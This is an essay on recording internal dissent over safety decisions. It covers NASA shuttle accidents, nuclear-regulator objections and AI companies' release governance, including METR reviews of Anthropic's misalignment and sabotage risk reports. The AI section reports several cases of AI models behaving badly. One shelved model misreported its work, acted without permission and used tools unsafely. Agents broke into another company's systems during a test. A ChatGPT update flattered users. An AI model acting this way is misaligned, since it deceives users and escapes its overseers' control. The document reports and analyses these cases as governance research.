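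But it is unclear whether a panel can do the same work in a seventh of the time. Under the 2023 directive, the agency had 10 business days to screen an objection and another 10 to appoint a panel, and the objector had up to 10 to comment on the summary of issues. Those steps alone could take longer than the whole new process. Full-time work should greatly reduce delays caused by other duties, but it should help less if a panel needs new calculations or advice from an outside laboratory.

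The screening tool has a more basic problem. Objectors often think the agency has underestimated a risk, so a tool that relies on the agency's existing estimate could give the lowest priority to the objections that most need attention. At Palo Verde, the owner calculated that the added risk was within the NRC's limits, but the panel later questioned one of the assumptions behind that calculation. A screener who accepted the original figure might have ranked Pruett's objection as minor. The NRC could reduce this danger by letting objectors challenge their rankings and having someone outside the responsible office assign them.

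King said the changes would not make reviews any less thorough. So far the evidence for the new process is mainly about speed. The agency tried it on two non-concurrences and finished them in an average of 7.5 business days. When it announced the changes, it had not reported a trial on a differing professional opinion, which usually takes more work. The changes also address the managers' concerns about workload in Harrison's review more directly than the objectors' concerns about whether the process worked.

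With so few cases, the NRC would struggle to notice if quality fell. Suppose that 20% of objections used to change a decision and that only 10% do under the new process. A standard statistical test would need about 200 cases under each process to detect that drop reliably, or 20 years of data for each at ten cases a year. The NRC could check sooner by giving a few closed cases each year to independent experts, with no deadline and without telling them the outcome, and seeing how often they reach a different conclusion.

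## Engineers' objections before and after spaceflight accidents

Nobody can be certain whether Troy Pruett was right about the Palo Verde generator, because the reactor never needed it. The evidence is clearer on some of the objections at NASA. The agency lost the space shuttles *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003, each with a crew of seven, and both times investigators could compare what engineers had said beforehand with what broke.

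### The seals on *Challenger*'s boosters

The shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters came in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. A pressure test in 1977 showed that the joints opened slightly under load when they should have closed. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, wrote that leaving the design alone was "unacceptable". His branch chief sent two more objections, in January 1978 and January 1979. The Rogers Commission found no reply to either, according to its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*. Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, pointed to successful test firings.

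The O-ring damage got worse in 1985. In January a shuttle launched with its O-rings at 53°F (12°C), the coldest yet, and hot gas blew past the first O-ring in one of the joints. After an April flight, engineers found that the first O-ring in a different type of joint had never sealed and that gas had begun to erode the backup. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, then imposed a "launch constraint", which was supposed to stop flights until somebody fixed the problem or showed that it was safe. He waived it for six flights in a row.

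Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist at Thiokol, warned his vice president in a memo on 31 July that if the same thing happened in a joint between segments, the result could be "a catastrophe of the highest order". In October his colleague Robert Ebeling began a memo with "HELP!" and complained that others in the company were obstructing the team assigned to fix the seals. But these memos stayed inside Thiokol. NASA's *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter of Marshall's official history, reports that nobody at Marshall saw them.

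NASA headquarters received a detailed briefing on the seals that August. The Rogers Commission thought the briefing contained enough information to justify a fix before the next flight, but the presenters concluded that it was safe to keep flying. According to NASA's history, Marshall had evidently told Thiokol to delete a sentence about cold weather making the problem worse.

In December, Marshall's engineering director wanted fewer old problems left open. Thiokol asked NASA to close the O-ring problem, saying a team was working on it, and Marshall's staff marked it closed five days before *Challenger*'s last launch. Mulloy later called the closure a mistake and testified that it had kept the launch constraint from coming up when managers reviewed the shuttle's readiness.

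### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986 forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time the next morning. The Rogers Commission pieced together what followed, mostly from testimony:

1. At 5:45 p.m. Thiokol told Marshall that it was worried about the cold. One Marshall manager took this as a recommendation to delay, and another did not.
2. At 8:45 p.m. Thiokol's engineers presented their charts by telephone. Robert Lund, their vice president, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F.
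3. George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled", but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy argued that the data did not support a temperature limit.
4. Thiokol's staff left the call for half an hour. Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson kept arguing against a launch until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior manager told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers made the decision.
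5. At about 11 p.m. Thiokol came back and recommended launching. A Marshall manager, Stanley Reinartz, asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke up.

Thiokol then faxed NASA a signed recommendation to launch. Mulloy showed it to Marshall's director at 5 a.m. and told him the two sides had resolved the issue. Mulloy and Reinartz had telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme's manager, around midnight, but they talked about the weather facing the ships that would recover the boosters. Aldrich and three other senior officials, including the launch director, testified that they never heard about Thiokol's objection.

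The Rogers Commission thought it highly unlikely that these officials would have launched if they had known all the facts. The officials had an obvious reason to say afterwards that they would not have launched, but Hardy's remark suggests that an objection from the contractor mattered. McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, testified to the Commission that NASA had asked for the reassessment, which Mulloy denied.

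The engineers' case was also weaker than it needed to be. When NASA asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he couldn't. The managers looked only at flights with O-ring damage, one of which had launched at 75°F, so they saw no link with temperature. Including the undamaged flights makes the link much clearer.

| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
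| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature had no effect on damage, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is 35 in 10,626, or about 1 in 300. This figure slightly overstates the evidence, because the investigators chose the dividing line after seeing the data. But anyone at Thiokol or NASA could have made this table beforehand, and it would have been harder to dismiss than Boisjoly's photographs of soot.

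### What the record added afterwards

Investigators identified the physical cause mostly from photographs and wreckage. Cameras had recorded black smoke puffing from a joint in the right booster at ignition, and searchers recovered the burnt section from the Atlantic. Thiokol's earlier tests helped explain why cold mattered. In one, an O-ring at 100°F kept its seal as the metal moved, while one at 50°F had not regained contact after ten minutes.

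The memos were more useful for explaining why NASA had flown. Without them, investigators might have blamed the accident on an unforeseeable flaw. But no memo recorded the most important dissent, the argument made by telephone on 27 January. According to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, McDonald, a witness, told the inquiry about the call.

According to NASA's history, the Commission "tended to read history backwards" and ignored reassuring test results. This is fair to the managers in one respect, because the warnings were among many reports that the joints were fine. But Boisjoly had identified the part that would fail and roughly how, so his warning was much more than a general worry that seemed prescient only in hindsight.

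The record also gave engineers a head start on the redesign. By August 1985 Thiokol had listed 43 possible changes to the joints between segments. One was a metal lip that would limit how far a joint could open, and Marshall had already ordered 72 booster segments that had it. The boosters that flew in 1988 had the lip, a third O-ring and heaters. No joint failure destroyed another shuttle in the program's remaining 110 launches. However, the lip came from a lighter booster already in development, and Boisjoly's memo had asked for a team to solve the problem but had not proposed a design.

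### *Columbia* and the missing photographs

On 16 January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off *Columbia*'s fuel tank and hit the left wing 82 seconds after launch. Engineers noticed it on film the next day, but no camera had a clear view of the damage. They made three separate attempts to get the military to photograph the wing in orbit:

- Bob Page, who led the group reviewing the launch film, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager.
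- Bob White, a manager at NASA's main shuttle contractor, asked another manager on behalf of engineers who were studying the impact.
- Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who helped to lead that study, e-mailed a manager in his own engineering division.

None of these requests went straight to Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the flight. CBS News reported that she asked who wanted the pictures and that, by her account, nobody said they did. NASA withdrew the one request that had reached the military. Wald and Schwartz (2003), in *Shuttle Inquiry Uncovers Flaws in Communication*, reported that a senior official at headquarters also turned down an Air Force agency's offer to help. Rocha drafted an e-mail that called the refusal "bordering on irresponsible", but he never sent it. *Columbia* broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February.

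The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that Rocha's group had no official place in the chain of command, which left it in "a kind of organizational limbo". Managers wanted evidence of serious damage before they would ask for pictures, but the engineers needed the pictures to provide that evidence. Lund had described a similar problem in 1986, when he found himself trying to prove that the booster would fail instead of being asked to show that it was ready.

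It is less certain that photographs would have saved the crew. Harold Gehman, the board's chairman, said it was unclear whether even the best spy satellites would have shown the damage, CBS News reported. If NASA had found the damage early, a rescue by the shuttle *Atlantis* would have been risky but perhaps possible.

NASA had handled a similar warning better in 1988. After debris hit *Atlantis* during a launch, mission control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera on the shuttle's robotic arm the next day. The board contrasted this with *Columbia* 14 years later, and blamed a lack of institutional memory. (*Columbia* carried no robotic arm on its last flight, so its crew could not have done the same inspection.)

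Foam had also gouged a booster three months before *Columbia* launched. Managers recorded this as an "action" rather than an "in-flight anomaly", so the rules did not require anyone to discuss it at *Columbia*'s readiness review. While *Columbia* was in orbit, Ham wrote that the argument for flying again after that incident "was lousy then and still is". She had been at the meeting where managers accepted that argument and had not questioned it.

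In a chapter on the "echoes" of *Challenger*, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's organisational failures had helped to cause both accidents. The repaired booster joint stayed in place through changes of staff because it was part of the hardware, but listening to worried engineers depended on each new set of managers learning to do it.

NASA later made some of that second lesson routine too. Every shuttle crew after *Columbia* inspected its heat shield in orbit, so no engineer had to persuade a manager to look. Preventing foam loss was harder. BTW Media reports that an independent group judged NASA had met 12 of the 15 recommendations due before the next flight. During that flight, in July 2005, another large piece of foam broke off.

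### The right to a Formal Dissent

NASA also wrote its Formal Dissent procedure, which it called "Dissenting Opinion" until 2020. Team members can use it to challenge a decision they think is not in NASA's best interests, if the matter is important enough for higher managers to review. Three groups of officials, responsible for engineering, safety and health, help run the procedure, according to slides from NASA (2023). Their line of authority is separate from the project managers', so they don't depend on the project for approval.

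According to NASA's slides, the two sides present a joint statement of facts, reasons and recommendations to the next level of management, and managers at least two levels above the original decision must also hear of it. Whoever decides must give the dissenter written reasons, and the documents go into the project's files. In an emergency, the two sides can argue the case aloud and write it up later. A dissenter who loses can appeal as far as the Administrator, who runs the agency.

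The two-level rule would have helped on the night before *Challenger*'s launch, because Mulloy and Reinartz could not have settled a Formal Dissent without telling Aldrich. But the procedure starts only when somebody invokes it. Thiokol's managers had withdrawn their objection, and nobody answered when Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed. Rocha's unsent e-mail suggests that an engineer can feel strongly about a decision and still hold back.

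NASA does not appear to publish how many Formal Dissents it receives or how many change a decision, so its procedure is even harder to assess than the nuclear regulator's.

### Why a safe flight proves so little

In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, opposed launching the shuttle *Discovery* until NASA redesigned some pieces of foam on the fuel tank. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, arguing that if foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could shelter on the International Space Station until another shuttle fetched them. Scolese and O'Connor agreed that the crew would probably be safe and did not try to stop the flight, but they kept their objection on the record. *Discovery* returned undamaged in July.

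It would be easy to count this as a false alarm. But suppose an engineer thinks a flight has a 1 in 100 chance of disaster and the managers think it is 1 in 1,000. If the two views start out equally credible, the chance that the engineer is right after *n* safe flights is

0.99ⁿ / (0.99ⁿ + 0.999ⁿ)

One safe flight lowers the engineer's chance of being right from 50% to 49.8%. It would take about 250 safe flights in a row to make the managers' figure ten times as likely to be right as the engineer's, and the shuttle flew only 135 times in 30 years. A single disaster of the kind the engineer feared would raise the engineer's chance of being right from 50% to 91%.

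*Challenger*'s managers made this error with less data. Mulloy argued on the eve of the launch that NASA had flown successfully 24 times under its existing rules. Even with a 12% risk of disaster on every launch, 24 safe flights in a row would happen about 5% of the time. Five of those flights came after Boisjoly's July memo, and each must have made his warning look a little more exaggerated. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, called this way of thinking "a kind of Russian roulette".

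The condition of the returning hardware is a better guide to a flight's risk than whether the crew survived. A burnt O-ring or a gouged wing shows how close the flight came to failing, and engineers can compare the damage with what they predicted. For *Discovery*, a reviewer could also ask whether Griffin had understood the risk and planned for it. He had done both better than the managers who launched *Challenger* in 1986, so his decision to launch was defensible even if the objectors' estimate of the risk was about right.

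### Starliner and the argument over bringing the crew home

In June 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule took its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the space station. The capsule lost some of its ability to manoeuvre as it approached the station, and its mission, planned for 8 to 14 days, was extended to 93 while engineers studied the thrusters.

NASA's staff disagreed about whether the two astronauts should return in the Starliner capsule. Charlie Precourt, a member of the agency's outside safety panel, later said some of the NASA groups involved in the decision "were not in concurrence". Many staff believed the sole aim was to find a way to return the crew on Starliner, according to *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*. In August NASA decided to send the capsule home empty. Bill Nelson, then the Administrator, mentioned the two lost shuttles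 when he announced the decision. Wilmore and Williams returned in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

Unlike in 1986 and 2003, the disagreement over Starliner reached NASA's top leadership, and the cautious side won. Starliner then landed safely without a crew, but that doesn't prove the doubters wrong, just as *Discovery*'s return didn't. It is less clear how much the Formal Dissent procedure helped, since a decision this prominent would probably have gone to the Administrator anyway.

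NASA's investigation report, published in February 2026, was much less flattering. Investigators found "leadership missteps" and "cultural breakdowns" as well as hardware faults, according to Ex Terra's *Report on Starliner Crewed Flight Test Investigation Released*, and made 61 recommendations (Michigan Public, 2026). Jared Isaacman, by then NASA's Administrator, called the failures of decision-making and leadership the "most troubling" part, SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* reports.

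Isaacman also reclassified the flight as a "Type A mishap", NASA's most serious category. According to ClickOrlando (2026), he thought the agency should have done so from the start, and blamed the delay on internal pressure to keep Boeing involved and flights on schedule. The safety panel said that declaring a mishap in 2024 would have put NASA's safety office in charge of the investigation, and that without that declaration people were unsure for too long who was responsible for the risk.

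Classification also caused trouble before both shuttle accidents. Staff marked the O-ring problem as closed before the Challenger accident and logged a foam strike as an "action" before the Columbia accident. An engineer who wants a problem examined may therefore do better to challenge its classification early than to wait and object to the flight.

### The Artemis II heat shield

Orion, the capsule NASA uses to carry astronauts around the Moon, flew without a crew on the Artemis I mission in 2022. Pieces of charred material broke off its heat shield during reentry. Engineers considered changing either the shield or the capsule's path through the atmosphere, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024). NASA concluded that gas building up inside the material had caused the damage. It decided to keep the shield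 for Artemis II and change the path.

Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat-shield researcher at NASA, objected in an open letter to Isaacman in January 2026. He argued that the agency did not fully understand why the material had cracked and that flying a crew anyway was "playing Russian roulette" (Fortune, 2026). Because Camarda no longer worked for NASA, the Formal Dissent procedure did not cover him, and no manager had to meet with him and write down which facts they agreed on.

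NASA answered the argument in public. The new path cut the time in hot plasma from about 14 minutes to 8, according to New Space Economy. Engineers had also exposed the structure beneath the shield to extreme heat for up to 10 minutes and concluded that the crew would survive even if part of the shield failed. In National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test*, Orion's manager, Howard Hu, said before the flight to expect some loss of material, but less than on Artemis I.

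The Artemis II capsule splashed down safely with four astronauts on 10 April 2026. Live Science's *Artemis II heat shield aced its blistering reentry, ghostly underwater photo reveals* reports that first inspections found much less material missing from the heat shield than on Artemis I, in both amount and size. The damage also matched NASA's ground tests, according to cislunarspace.cn's *NASA Releases Initial Artemis II Post-Flight Assessment* (2026).

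This is better evidence for NASA's side than the safe landing alone, because Hu had predicted roughly what the shield would look like. Suppose there was a 90% chance of seeing this result if NASA understood the cause, and a 50% chance if it didn't, since a gentler path might reduce the damage anyway. Someone who was 50% confident that NASA understood the cause should now be about 64% confident. Camarda could still be right that the risk was higher than NASA believed.

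FOX 35 Orlando's *How did Artemis II's heat shield perform?* reports that NASA planned to cut samples from the shield and X-ray it at Marshall over the summer. If NASA finds hidden cracks where its model predicted none, they would support Camarda's argument despite the safe landing. The results matter less for later crews than they might have, because NASA intends to fit the capsules for its lunar landings with a more permeable shield that lets the gas escape.

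## How AI companies record disagreement about releases

An engineer at NASA can take a Formal Dissent up to the Administrator. The leading AI companies publish long safety policies, but these cover who approves a model in much more detail than what happens when an employee disagrees with the approval. Most of the detailed disagreement that outsiders can read comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews some of Anthropic's risk reports.

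### Who decides

OpenAI's main policy is its Preparedness Framework. In the April 2025 version, a Safety Advisory Group appointed by the company's leaders reviews test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a delegate decides and can reject the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI commits to documenting the group's recommendation and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. The framework has no provision for members of the group to add a minority view.

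Some of this may be changing. In May 2026, OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit new laws, but it described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting its safety rules.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gave the decision about a release to the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer". They had to report it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who hold no company stock and elect most of the board. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the new version describes its governance commitments as similar to the earlier ones.

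According to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026), the Trust has been able to request an external review of a risk report since April 2026, and it must approve the reviewers Anthropic picks. These powers do not include a vote on releases. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested a review by the time of the August report.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework gives the least detail. The 2025 versions require a suitable corporate body to approve a model that reaches a dangerous level of capability, and the February version lists three internal councils as examples. The framework does not specify how a council settles a disagreement, who can overrule it, or whether a member can record a dissent.

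All three companies have some channel for employees' concerns, but the channels mostly deal with broken rules. Anthropic's staff could anonymously notify the Responsible Scaling Officer of possible noncompliance, and in early 2026 the company expanded its reporting channels and added a way to make informal inquiries. An employee might instead object that a release follows every rule but is still a bad idea. Troy Pruett's complaint about the Palo Verde reactor was partly of this kind, since the nuclear regulator's rules arguably allowed the reactor to keep running. He could take that objection to a review panel at the regulator. None of the AI companies' policies seems to offer an equivalent.

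### METR's objections to Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic now publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Its *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, covers the risk of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic argues, roughly, that the models probably aren't hiding strong abilities and are very unlikely to have a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It also argues that if they do misbehave in some situations, monitoring and other safeguards will probably prevent a catastrophe.

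In October, three METR researchers assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk from its models in July 2026 was low. They thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and they gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one, so the results offer limited reassurance, much as a safe shuttle flight was only weak evidence that the shuttle was safe.

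A manager who remembered only that METR had agreed with Anthropic would miss the difference in their reasons, which matters for the next model. If good alignment training keeps the risk low, the same training might keep it low next year, but if the models are safe because they can't do enough damage, the reassurance gets weaker as they become more capable.

METR's reviewers saw Anthropic's internal version of the report. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders can read that conclusion but can't check it against the examples.

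Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, and did neither. It commented on a draft, and METR then made small changes to the wording and method but kept its conclusions. A week after the review came out, Mowshowitz (2026) published a long reply by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei was responding to a list of criticisms from Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy. Amodei defended the company's changes to its safety policy as necessary for flexibility, but Calvin's list was about Anthropic's general conduct and did not include METR's objections.

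### Agreeing with the result but not the reasons

METR's reviews resemble concurring opinions more than dissents. In each of the four reviews below, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but criticized how the company had reached it. The first is *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The second (METR, May 2026) and the fourth, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), both concern the danger that AI will speed up AI research.

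| METR's review | Risk in question | METR on the conclusion | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Agreed that the risk was low | The models might have "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the tests would not expose |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 automating research | Agreed that the risk was very low | The evidence in the report was inadequate |
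| October 2026 | Misalignment in July 2026 models | Agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low | Anthropic had not come close to ruling out misalignment |
| November 2026 | July 2026 models speeding up research | Agreed that the risk was low | The models might already have crossed an early warning threshold |

The second review came close to a dissent. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied only on the report. It agreed because of other evidence since the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of any public sign that the model had automated a key field of research.

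Anthropic's evidence included a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse for the results to show much about the overall risk. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Such an error matters more in a small survey, but it is worth avoiding in any record of opinion. Stanley Reinartz similarly treated silence as an answer the night before *Challenger*'s launch.

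The November review concerned a doubt that Anthropic had expressed more strongly in private than in public. In August the company said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. But the private version also included the sentence "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

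The public version of the 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq similarly left out many of the qualifications in the classified one. The consequences in Anthropic's case were far smaller, and a company has legitimate reasons to keep some research secret, but a reader of the public report would have thought Anthropic was more certain than it was.

According to a Japanese news report by Akinai Kanehiro (2026), from 15 October Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, and had no veto over what they published about risk. The October reviewers had started work earlier and did not benefit from the improved access. Anthropic could still redact confidential information, and it redacted heavily in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, but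 Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that the details could help other developers.

METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is a useful compromise because readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing. The risk reports themselves still rest largely on what the company chooses to report. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* pointed out this weakness when Anthropic introduced its new policy.

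Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in a METR pilot that produced the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on the danger from AI agents that the companies use internally. An outside body can therefore examine several developers at once, but it cannot know about an employee's private doubts unless somebody mentions them.

### Anthropic's internal reviews

Anthropic has also published criticism by its own staff. In October 2025 it released its first risk report of this kind, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), as practice for later obligations. Alongside METR's review, it included an internal review by two employees, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, who were not among the report's four named authors. Anthropic shared drafts of the report and other material with METR for its review, and provided non-public material again for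 METR's 2026 *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

The internal review is probably the closest any of the three companies has come to publishing an attributed dissent, because readers can compare a signed argument with a signed critique from inside the same company. The reviewers also know things an outsider might not think to ask about.

But internal reviewers are assigned to give their opinion, unlike an employee who volunteers an objection. This should reduce the penalty for dissenting, as it does for a devil's advocate, though reviewers, unlike a devil's advocate, are free to agree. It also means the public hears only from the two chosen reviewers, and not from employees whom nobody asked. The reviewers still work for the company they are assessing, and on their next project they may need support from the people who wrote the report.

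The reviews also came too late to affect the releases. The 2025 pilot covered models that Anthropic had already deployed that summer. METR (2026) published its review of a report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 about a month after the report came out, when the model was already public. The two reviews in autumn 2026 appeared roughly three and four months after the mid-July date they covered. The reviews could influence later models, but for the models under review they had much the same problem as the late ruling on Palo Verde.

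Anthropic's August report has a section on the reviews the company carries out before it starts using a model internally, when an objection would have a better chance of affecting the outcome. The report also includes a review in which Claude, the company's own AI model, evaluates the risk assessment. Claude's review may catch errors in the reasoning, but it can't provide much independent assurance about whether Claude itself is misaligned.

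### OpenAI and the model it didn't release

In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

OpenAI's model could finish harder tasks without help than its predecessor, but it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to continue without asking permission, and it sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that researchers had raised these concerns during internal testing. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, also attributed the decision to hold back the model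 to concerns from OpenAI's researchers.

So employees apparently raised a problem and the company changed its plans. The public accounts leave out most of what one would need to know to learn from the episode:

- The researchers may have been objecting to a launch that managers wanted, or they may just have been reporting test results, as their job required.
- OpenAI has not said what its Safety Advisory Group recommended or whether the members agreed.
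- Somebody may have argued that the model was safe enough to release. If so, that person is the dissenter, and the objection would be worth keeping in case the company turns out to have been too cautious.
- It isn't clear whether OpenAI had fixed the bar before it saw the results.
- The announcement concerned a public release, so employees may have gone on using the model.

The last question matters because a model that exceeds its instructions could also do harm inside the company. Jain said OpenAI wanted development to be safe both internally and when it shipped a model to users. OpenAI described an alignment test that the earlier GPT-6 Astra had to pass before internal use.

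If the researchers persuaded everyone, there may be no dissent on file, as when a judge's draft dissent persuades the other judges. OpenAI's records would then contain only the objections that failed, and anyone who later studied those records would underestimate how much good the objectors did.

The public heard about these researchers because OpenAI shelved the model. Researchers may have raised equally serious concerns about earlier models that OpenAI released anyway. Without a count of those cases, nobody can tell how often such warnings succeed.

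The timing of the researchers' warnings about GPT-6.1 may have made managers more receptive than usual. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites that incident and early signs of dangerous hacking ability in Astra as reasons for tighter safeguards. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer, restarting the biggest on 28 August. The accident clearly affected those decisions, and the warnings came soon afterwards, when ignoring them would have been unusually awkward.

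### What the law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and has the most detailed rules on internal warnings. It protects employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act. They can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate.

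Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least every quarter, except for anyone accused of wrongdoing in the report.

This gives AI staff a protected way to go around their managers and a duty to keep the board informed, both of which *Challenger*'s engineers lacked. But the law sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk, which must be one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, through a few listed kinds of harm. A researcher's concern that GPT-6.1 Astra was too dishonest to release might not have met that standard. A quarterly update could also reach the directors well after a launch.

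New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. It has no whistleblower rules, so employees must rely on the state's general labour law, which protects people who warn a supervisor about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have made developers keep detailed test records while a model was in use and for five years afterwards. Later amendments brought the Act closer to California's law.

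The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Under its safety chapter, signatories agree to let staff challenge decisions about the most serious risks and to remind staff each year of the company's whistleblower policy. They also promise not to retaliate against people who take information about such risks to the authorities. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has also covered breaches of the AI Act.

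The code requires companies to document their decisions more fully than either state law does. Companies must keep track of their key decisions about serious risks. Before a launch, they must send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies going ahead and describes how they made the decision, including whether outside evaluators influenced it. A company could mention an internal disagreement in that description, but the code does not require it to, and the full report is not public.

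California's record-keeping rules mainly concern what companies publish. A developer that redacts one of its required safety documents must describe the redaction, give a reason and keep the full text for five years. This would help an investigator recover a warning that the company redacted from a risk report, but not one that an employee gave in a meeting and nobody wrote down.

These laws mostly treat an objection as a disclosure, in which somebody reveals a danger or a breach to a person who can act on it. A dissent within a decision is different because the people deciding may already know all the facts, and the dissenter thinks they have weighed them badly. Whistleblowing also tends to happen after the internal argument has failed. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) links OpenAI's more cautious mood in September 2026 to resignations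 and public warnings from former researchers, as well as to the security incidents. Those warnings may have influenced the company, but former employees can no longer take part in its decisions.

### Has a record ever changed a decision?

METR's objections have led to changes in Anthropic's documents. METR reviewed two versions of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, written about three weeks apart, and expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the second. It expected similar changes after its review in May. Correcting a survey count or a weak argument is worthwhile, but no public evidence shows that any of METR's reviews caused Anthropic to withdraw or delay a model. METR agreed each time that the risk was low, which gave Anthropic little reason to do either.

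GPT-6.1 Astra is the best candidate for a release that internal objections stopped, with the reservations above. Another possible case is the erotic chat feature that OpenAI planned for ChatGPT and shelved in March 2026. *OpenAI shelves ChatGPT adult mode, pivoting away from consumer gambles* (2026), published by The Daily Perspective, a news site that has since closed, reported that staff had objected and that advisers had warned the chatbot could become a "suicide coach". But investors also had doubts, the age-checking system made too many errors, and the company wanted to focus on other products. Any of these reasons might have been enough to shelve the feature without the staff's objections.

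An earlier case from OpenAI is better documented. In April 2025 the company released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily. According to OpenAI, some expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company launched the update because other tests looked good and trial users seemed to like it. Users complained, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update within a few days.

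Later evidence showed that the testers were right, but the complaints, rather than their warning, probably caused the withdrawal. The warning had more effect afterwards, when OpenAI used it to explain what had gone wrong. The company called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to let concerns of this kind block a release even when the measurements looked good. It is unclear whether that promise affected the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra 17 months later.

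## A dissent record for AI deployment decisions

Some of OpenAI's testers were right about the flattering ChatGPT update, but the company can't judge from one correct warning how much weight to give the next. To do that, it would have to record each disagreement in a form that later evidence can settle, and then check who was right. No AI company appears to do this for its deployment decisions. Courts, central banks and engineering agencies provide evidence for some parts of this procedure, and the rest is a matter of judgement.

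| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Everyone involved writes down a view before the discussion | Evidence from the FOMC and from experiments |
| Each objection has a specific claim, a probability, a date and a test | Judgement, prompted by the trouble vague warnings had at NASA |
| Only the reviewer sees who wrote what | Judgement, with some evidence of a dissent penalty |
| Events agreed in advance reopen the decision | Judgement |
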